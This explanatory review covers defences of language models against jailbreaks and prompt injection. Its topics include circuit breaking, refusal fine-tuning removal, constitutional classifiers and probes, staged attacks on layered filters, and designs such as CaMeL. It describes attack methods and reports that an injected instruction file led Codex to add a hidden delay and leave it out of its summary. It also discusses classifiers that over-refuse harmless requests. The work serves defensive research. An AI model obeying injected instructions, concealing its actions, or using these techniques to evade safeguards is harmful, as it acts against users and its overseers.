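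Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. The same team devised an attack that tries to make a model reason less. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can help smaller open models too, but found that it consistently lowered robustness when the intermediate reasoning was exposed. A longer chain of thought has more room for harmful details, which can do damage even if the final answer is a refusal.

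Extra reasoning seems to complement adversarial training rather than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked data can increase this benefit. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps a model recombine what it learned in training, so it helps more when parts of the attack resemble the training data.

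### Training on a model's internal activations

An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but every wording has to pass through the model's activations, so two kinds of training target the activations instead of the text.

In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's activations. A search finds the change at chosen layers that most pushes the model towards an unwanted output, and the developer trains the model to behave well despite it. Activations are continuous, so the search can use gradients, as ordinary training does, which is awkward with words. One such change may represent many attacks that nobody has written yet. It may also correspond to no possible text, in which case the developer is training the model against an attack it will never face.

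Circuit breaking tries to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers. Let $h_0$ be the model's original activations and $h_\theta$ its activations during the new training. In outline, the training minimises

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}})-h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert+\max\{0,\;\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\}.$$

The first term keeps the activations for harmless text $x_{\text{safe}}$ close to their original values. The second reaches zero once the activations for harmful text $x_{\text{harm}}$ are at an angle of at least 90° to the originals. If this works, a model that has started a harmful answer can no longer continue it coherently, whatever its first words were.

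*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breaking, both alone and with latent adversarial training, to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the combination tended to resist some text attacks better. Both were much less effective against someone who could change the model itself.

### When anyone can retrain the model

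The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and can train it further. The developer cannot recall the copies. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but further training easily removes it. Qi and colleagues retrained the refusal-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

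According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer also consistently undid earlier tamper-resistance methods. They tried to keep hazardous biology knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters by pretraining them on filtered text. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers, which caught about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strict version removed every flagged document, while a milder one used a classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless biology texts. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

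The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other methods could. That is still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens the models trained on, so a well-funded attacker could try more. The unfiltered model also knew fairly little, scoring 50% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing would score 25%. The researchers didn't test more capable models, so the result may not hold for them.

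Circuit breaking helped when a user or a search tool supplied the missing information, so it complements filtering. No defence or combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. Filtering also seems less suited to harms that need no special knowledge, such as harassment.

Tests of open-weight models should therefore assume that no safety classifiers are running. For the safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without these classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' services.

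### Refusal figures from 2026

A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. On plain requests, the best models have had little room to improve for some time. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of prohibited requests. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the February 2026 model refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context.

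Newer models do not always handle harmful requests better. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the safeguards used in the public product, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

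Figures are lower under attack, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra with cyber jailbreaks. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was not stable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both November models for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports an outside comparison of four companies' models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more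 than $14,200. FAR.AI calls the test a floor, since a determined attacker would go beyond published techniques. The test also covered each model's safeguards together, so the two good results cannot be attributed to refusal training alone.

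## Filters that watch a model's inputs and outputs

A developer who relies on refusal training has to retrain the whole model after each new kind of jailbreak, then check that nothing else has got worse. A filter is easier to replace because it is separate from the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned to filters after finding in early experiments that training a model on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. Anthropic now runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

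### From written rules to a trained filter

A Constitutional Classifier gets its name from its constitution, a list of rules in plain English that describes which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines. The allowed categories matter as much as the blocked ones, because without them the classifier tends to block anything that mentions chemicals. Sharma's team at Anthropic builds the classifiers in five steps:

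1. People write the constitution.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers train smaller language models to label the examples, and add a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like.
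5. The developers set a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request or reply.

If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to collect.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request before the model answers. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, so that users don't have to wait for a check at the end. After each token $t$, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as $p_t$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. A reply therefore gets through only if

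$$\max_t\, p_t\le\tau.$$

A single high score can block a reply, so the system is more likely to block a harmless answer by mistake if the answer is long. A user may also have read the start of a harmful reply before the system stops it.

### Two versions and two kinds of test

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it over two months and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 made a serious attempt, and usage records suggest they spent more than 3,000 hours in total.

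None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the most successful attacker answered six across multiple reports. Many of the better submissions exploited the automated grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One attack appeared to succeed completely because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm.

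The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that answers only some of the questions is also worrying. Sharma's team focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an expert who needs help with only one step.

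The early version was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The better-known figures come from a later version, which used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. In automated tests with synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the study appeared, people had spent thousands of hours attacking the early version, but the later one had faced mainly automated attacks.

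A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the study, reports that 339 participants passed at least one question and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have had to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a real product.

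### Reading the request and the reply together

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its bug bounty on to the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still worked on the 2025 design. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. Output obfuscation disguises the reply, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without seeing the request.

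Disguises tend to give the attacker worse answers, because handling the disguise takes up some of the model's effort. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two suggests that a better disguise might lower the score even less.

Both attacks exploit the fact that neither classifier compares the reply with the request. Cunningham's team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the request. Attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

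To save money, the team then put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one, an arrangement called a cascade. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering.

### Probes

The final system's first stage is a probe. A model computes its activations anyway, so a probe only has to multiply them by a set of learned weights and add up the results:

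$$z_t=w^\top\psi_t+b.$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the model's activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and a high score $z_t$ suggests harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

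Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. The second gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores and mostly ignored the rest. This helped because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply.

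Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful ones. Training on long prompts helped, but took 22 times the resources. The team instead scored windows of ten tokens and kept the highest score, which reduced the miss rate to 3%.

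The same probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21% of them. Google DeepMind has used what it learned to deploy probes on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output, but *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which attackers got past classifiers that read activations.

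### The 2026 system and its results

In Anthropic's final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then decides using both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with the two intermediate designs and their own version of the 2025 system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

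| System | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

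The final system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the exchange classifier and about 1/29 as much as the 2025 design. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The 0.05% refusal rate is the share of all queries, including any harmful ones, that the system would have refused in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic presents it as a large drop from 0.38% in 2025, but the team's version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than either intermediate design.

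Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities. Finding only one is encouraging, but the difference could easily be luck.

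A bug bounty can also miss what more skilled attackers would find. In the bounty for the two-stage cascade, nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that an attack must get past three layers, such as an input filter, refusal training and an output filter, and that each misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets through is

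$$0.05\times0.05\times0.05=0.000125=0.0125\%,$$

or 1 attack in 8,000. If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 5%, or 1 in 20, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss greatly increases the share of attacks that get through. Suppose 1% of attacks get past all three layers for a shared reason, such as an unusual disguise absent from their training data, and the other misses are independent. Each layer still misses 5% of attacks by itself, but together they let through just over 1%, about 80 times the rate if all misses were independent. A fourth layer that missed the same 1% would hardly help.

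Filters from one developer are likely to share blind spots because they often learn from the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 recorded attacks. The scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than with a probe's scores, even though all three learned from similar data. Combining a probe with one classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute.

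The effect of a second filter also depends on how the developer connects it to the first. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, with independent errors:

- If either filter can block a request, the pair misses 0.25% of attacks but blocks about 2% of harmless requests.
- If both filters must flag a request before the system blocks it, the pair blocks only 0.01% of harmless requests but misses about 9.8% of attacks.

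A cascade is close to the second arrangement, because the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage lets through. Cunningham's team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and used the second stage to clear the harmless requests that were also flagged.

Measurements from the 2025 study suggest that layers add protection. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, a model with only refusal training gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. But the prompts were recorded, and a real attacker could revise them after each failure.

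### When a pipeline reveals which layer blocked a request

The figure of 1 in 8,000 applies only if an attacker has to beat every layer at once. If each try has an independent 5% chance at each of three layers, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked will need 8,000 tries on average. But if the system also reveals which layer blocked the attempt, and the attacker can keep whatever worked against the earlier layers, the attacker can beat the layers one at a time. Each layer then takes about 20 tries, or 60 in total, even though the layers are no weaker than before.

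McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline from open-weight models, with one filter before and one after a model of 14 billion parameters. They tested attacks on it using requests that have no innocent purpose. An existing attack that rewords each request persuasively, with up to 40 attempts per request, never got past the whole pipeline. Their own attack, STACK, worked on one component at a time and then combined the results. It succeeded on 71% of the requests after 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

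Hiding which layer blocked a request would make this attack harder but would not prevent every staged attack. The researchers also developed attacks against their own stand-in pipeline, then tried them on the target. The attacks succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 hours of computation to develop, although the researchers used access to the target's individual filters to choose the best candidates.

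The pipeline was weaker than a commercial one in some ways. Its filters were fairly small, and the output filter checked the reply only after it was complete. McKenzie's team expects that the transferred attack would have failed against a filter that checks the reply as the model writes it. But the pipeline also refused 15% of harmless requests, far more than a company could accept, which should have made it harder to attack. The team also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately.

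McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers:

- make every refusal look the same, whether it comes from a filter or from the model;
- run a request through every stage even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage objected;
- keep the filters and their close relatives private, since an attacker can practise on a published copy;
- train filters on private data or build them from unpublished models, so that an attacker's stand-in resembles them less.

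This advice conflicts with legitimate users' desire to know why the system refused them. Anthropic's API tells developers which classifier blocked a request, according to the company's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. When Anthropic (2026) made more of Fable 5's safeguards visible to users in June, it conceded that the change would make the safeguards easier to work around. It expected to block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

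### Missed attacks and false positives

Any filter with an adjustable threshold can catch more attacks by blocking more harmless requests. The trade is expensive because harmful requests are rare. If a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and a filter misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

$$\frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m)+(1-h)f}.$$

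The true value of $h$ is hard to know, but Anthropic's 2026 system refuses only 1 query in 2,000 altogether, so the harmful requests it catches must be rarer than that. The table assumes that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 in a million. The error rates come from four of the classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested. The harmless requests were ordinary coding requests, and the harmful ones were disguised requests for help with cyberattacks.

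| Classifier | Harmful requests missed, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe designed by an automated search | 28 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 21 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| Simple probe with a moving average | 14 | 10,100 | 0.8% |
| Probe that uses only its highest scores | 4 | 18,800 | 0.5% |

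The last classifier stops 24 more harmful requests than the first but also blocks about 17,800 more harmless ones, or roughly 740 for each additional harmful request stopped. Even the first blocks about 14 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. These are four different classifiers, not one classifier at four thresholds, and some others in the study did worse on both measures.

A second check eases this trade-off. When Kramár's team had Gemini 2.5 Flash recheck the 8% of requests where a probe was least certain, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

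People with harmless questions about security get false alarms more often than other users. The automatically designed probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary coding requests but 5% of harmless security questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the security questions. Kramár and colleagues accepted this difference when they set their thresholds, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as 10 times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. A developer more worried about attacks would give missed attacks more weight.

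Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that Claude Fable 5's classifiers block anyway. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only these requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Before restoring the model after a suspension in June 2026, the company also trained a new classifier against one reported technique. The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

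Users noticed the false positives. A scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Fable 5's filter flagged "Hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The system usually passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so a false positive often results in a weaker answer rather than no answer.

Developers can also improve the classifier itself, which may reduce false positives without letting through more attacks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that it would otherwise have to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests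 are passed to the weaker model, mostly because the new classifier allows everyday questions about health and education. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't report how many it misses. Anthropic still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a legitimate researcher and an attacker may ask for the same thing, and plans to give verified researchers separate access.

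## Protecting agents from hostile instructions in what they read

In prompt injection, the hostile text comes from an email, web page or file that the agent reads, not from the user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks an AI system to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the system can still control its decision if it obeys a sentence hidden in their CV telling it to approve the CV.

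### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside content as a single sequence of tokens. Markers may show where each part begins, but the model has only a learned tendency to respect them, and no mechanism enforces the boundaries.

Web software has long had a similar flaw. Suppose the bookshop's search page pastes the customer's words into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. A customer who types SQL instead of a book title may get the database to run it, and could then read or change every record. Programmers can prevent this attack, known as SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which keep the customer's words separate from the command so that the database never runs them as SQL. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

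The fix used for databases does not carry over to language models. A database can handle commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts tokens, so it has no separate channel for the CV. Agents also have to take some direction from what they read, whereas a database never needs to obey a search term. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to use the amount and payee in the bill, and one who asks it to do everything on a to-do list wants it to follow the list.

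David C therefore prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a program with authority that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage a confused model can do, and perhaps not using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### Ranking instructions by source

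*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to defer to the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. Typically the developer ranks above the user, and the user ranks above anything a tool returns. For example, a model that has learned this ranking should summarise an email but ignore an order in it to forward the user's inbox.

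According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original method had three ranks and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them. The 2026 method uses five ranks and treats some violations as worse than others. For example, a web page overriding the platform's safety rules is a more serious failure than a conflict between two low-ranking sources.

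Ranking only works if the software around the model labels text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to follow the ranking gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, so an attacker who can forge the label benefits from the training.

A label can also be misleading without being forged. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a simulated example. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex read a file of instructions about each project and treat it as trusted. NVIDIA's red team created a project with a malicious dependency (outside code that the project uses), which replaced the instruction file when it ran. The user had asked Codex only to change a greeting, but Codex followed the new file, added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its summary. Codex had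 no internet access during the task, but this didn't prevent the attack because the hostile code was already in the project.

OpenAI concluded that the attack added little risk, since anyone who controls a dependency can already run code, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. However, the attack made the agent act against the user and hid the result from the person who would review it. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to specific versions, protecting instruction files from changes, and monitoring for unexpected edits.

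Attackers can also target coding agents without using a malicious dependency. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, researchers showed that instructions planted in a GitHub issue, a kind of public bug report, could lead Anthropic's Claude Code to run an attacker's code and expose credentials. Anthropic issued several patches. The same researchers found serious flaws in Google's coding agent and a problem with Codex's instruction file.

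### Detecting hostile content

A developer can also try to remove hostile instructions before the agent reads them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach and others on simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks. Its 389 cases each paired one of 57 user tasks with an attacker's goal. For each goal, a language model revised the hostile instructions over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback.

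One filter, PIGuard, deletes sentences that look like injected instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. It also deleted information the agent needed, so the agent completed only 44% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 67% without the filter. Another filter, DataFilter, barely reduced the number of tasks completed, but let through 33% of the revised attacks. Marking outside content as data, without removing anything, only reduced the attack success rate from 52% to 47%.

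Filters like these look for text that reads like an instruction, so they can miss hostile text that doesn't, such as a false bill that names the wrong payee. PIGuard did worst on requests that left the choice of action to the content, such as "do the tasks on my list". Attacks succeeded in 54% of those cases, though there were only 24, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. Developers could retrain the filter on the new attacks, but Ma and colleagues note that an attacker could then repeat the search. Nasr and colleagues had already broken twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

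### CaMeL on one email task

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. Protection then doesn't depend on the agent recognising the attack.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work but never sees outside content, while a quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

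1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only something in the form of an email address.
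4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy for the email tool. It sends the reminder if the user's settings mark the address as trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a planted order to forward the whole inbox. Even if the order fools the quarantined model, that model can't add a forwarding step, because the privileged model wrote the program before either model read the email. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 two-model design, which lacked labels and policies, had no defence against this substitution. CaMeL adds both and catches the substitution at the last step, unless the user approves the strange address out of habit. Willison worries that users will do this, and mentions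 that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL applies them to one tool call at a time. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), this means it can't naturally express a rule about a whole task, such as a requirement to close every security incident before finishing. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the complete plan before any tool runs and prompts the privileged model to repair a plan that breaks a rule.

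CaMeL controls an agent's actions but not everything the agent tells the user. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a summary of a hostile document could still contain a false instruction that a person might follow.

The design also works badly for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they often have to see a page before they can decide what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents. Its version restricts how the agent can use the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, but it doesn't include security policies. An attacker could therefore still do some damage by supplying false information to a plan that the agent follows correctly.

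### Security and lost usefulness

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on the same tasks, using the original software and policies. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the share of revised attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
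| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but lowered the agents' task completion rates by 25 to 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained little protection because it already resisted most of these attacks, yet its completion rate still fell by 30 points. Earlier researchers had found that on a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model they tried. It also let through no attacks, but any agent that takes no actions would get the same result.

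Other papers describe the loss of usefulness as smaller. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it "comparatively modest", and Tallam and Miller cite another source's completion rate of 67% on the benchmark that Ma's team adapted. Part of the difference may arise because Ma's team used companies' cheaper models and left out one group of tasks.

Less restrictive designs may keep agents more useful. A system called ROPE checks only the source of an action's sensitive details, such as the payee in a bank transfer. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 60% of tasks and let through 4.4% of attacks. Some of Ma's team also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 defences and found that most could not support tasks where the agent must read something to find out what to do.

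### Attack rates and the number of attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in which people planted hostile instructions in material read by agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

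The low rate for Opus 4.5 came from about 12,000 attempts, and attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. They succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. One attack template worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which are advantages a real attacker might lack. But they had only one turn to succeed, and most of the models had their reasoning turned off.

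*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger competition, which drew about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attacks through third-party content succeeded 27.1% of the time, while direct attacks by users succeeded 5.7% of the time. OpenAI's own tests in August 2026 showed the same pattern at much lower rates. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks hidden in content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

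Anthropic's figures for several Claude models show how much an attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts. The table below combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for the two newest models. The last column shows what the rate would be if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

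| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker a lot, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts in 60 of 100 scenarios and never succeeds in the other 40. The overall success rate is 6% after one attempt and about 39% after ten, then levels off at 60% because further attempts can't help in the other 40 scenarios.

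A success rate per attack can also obscure the effect of repeated attempts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent with Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but Anthropic calculated the rate as the share of attacks that succeeded, so it does not show in how many environments at least one attack worked.

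An attacker who plants instructions on a public web page may not need to try repeatedly, because many agents can read the same page. If the instructions work 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read them, they will hijack 20 agents on average.

### Better training or architectural limits

Some people think better training will make prompt injection manageable. In results published in July 2026, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Unlike CaMeL, training also leaves the agent free to do open-ended work.

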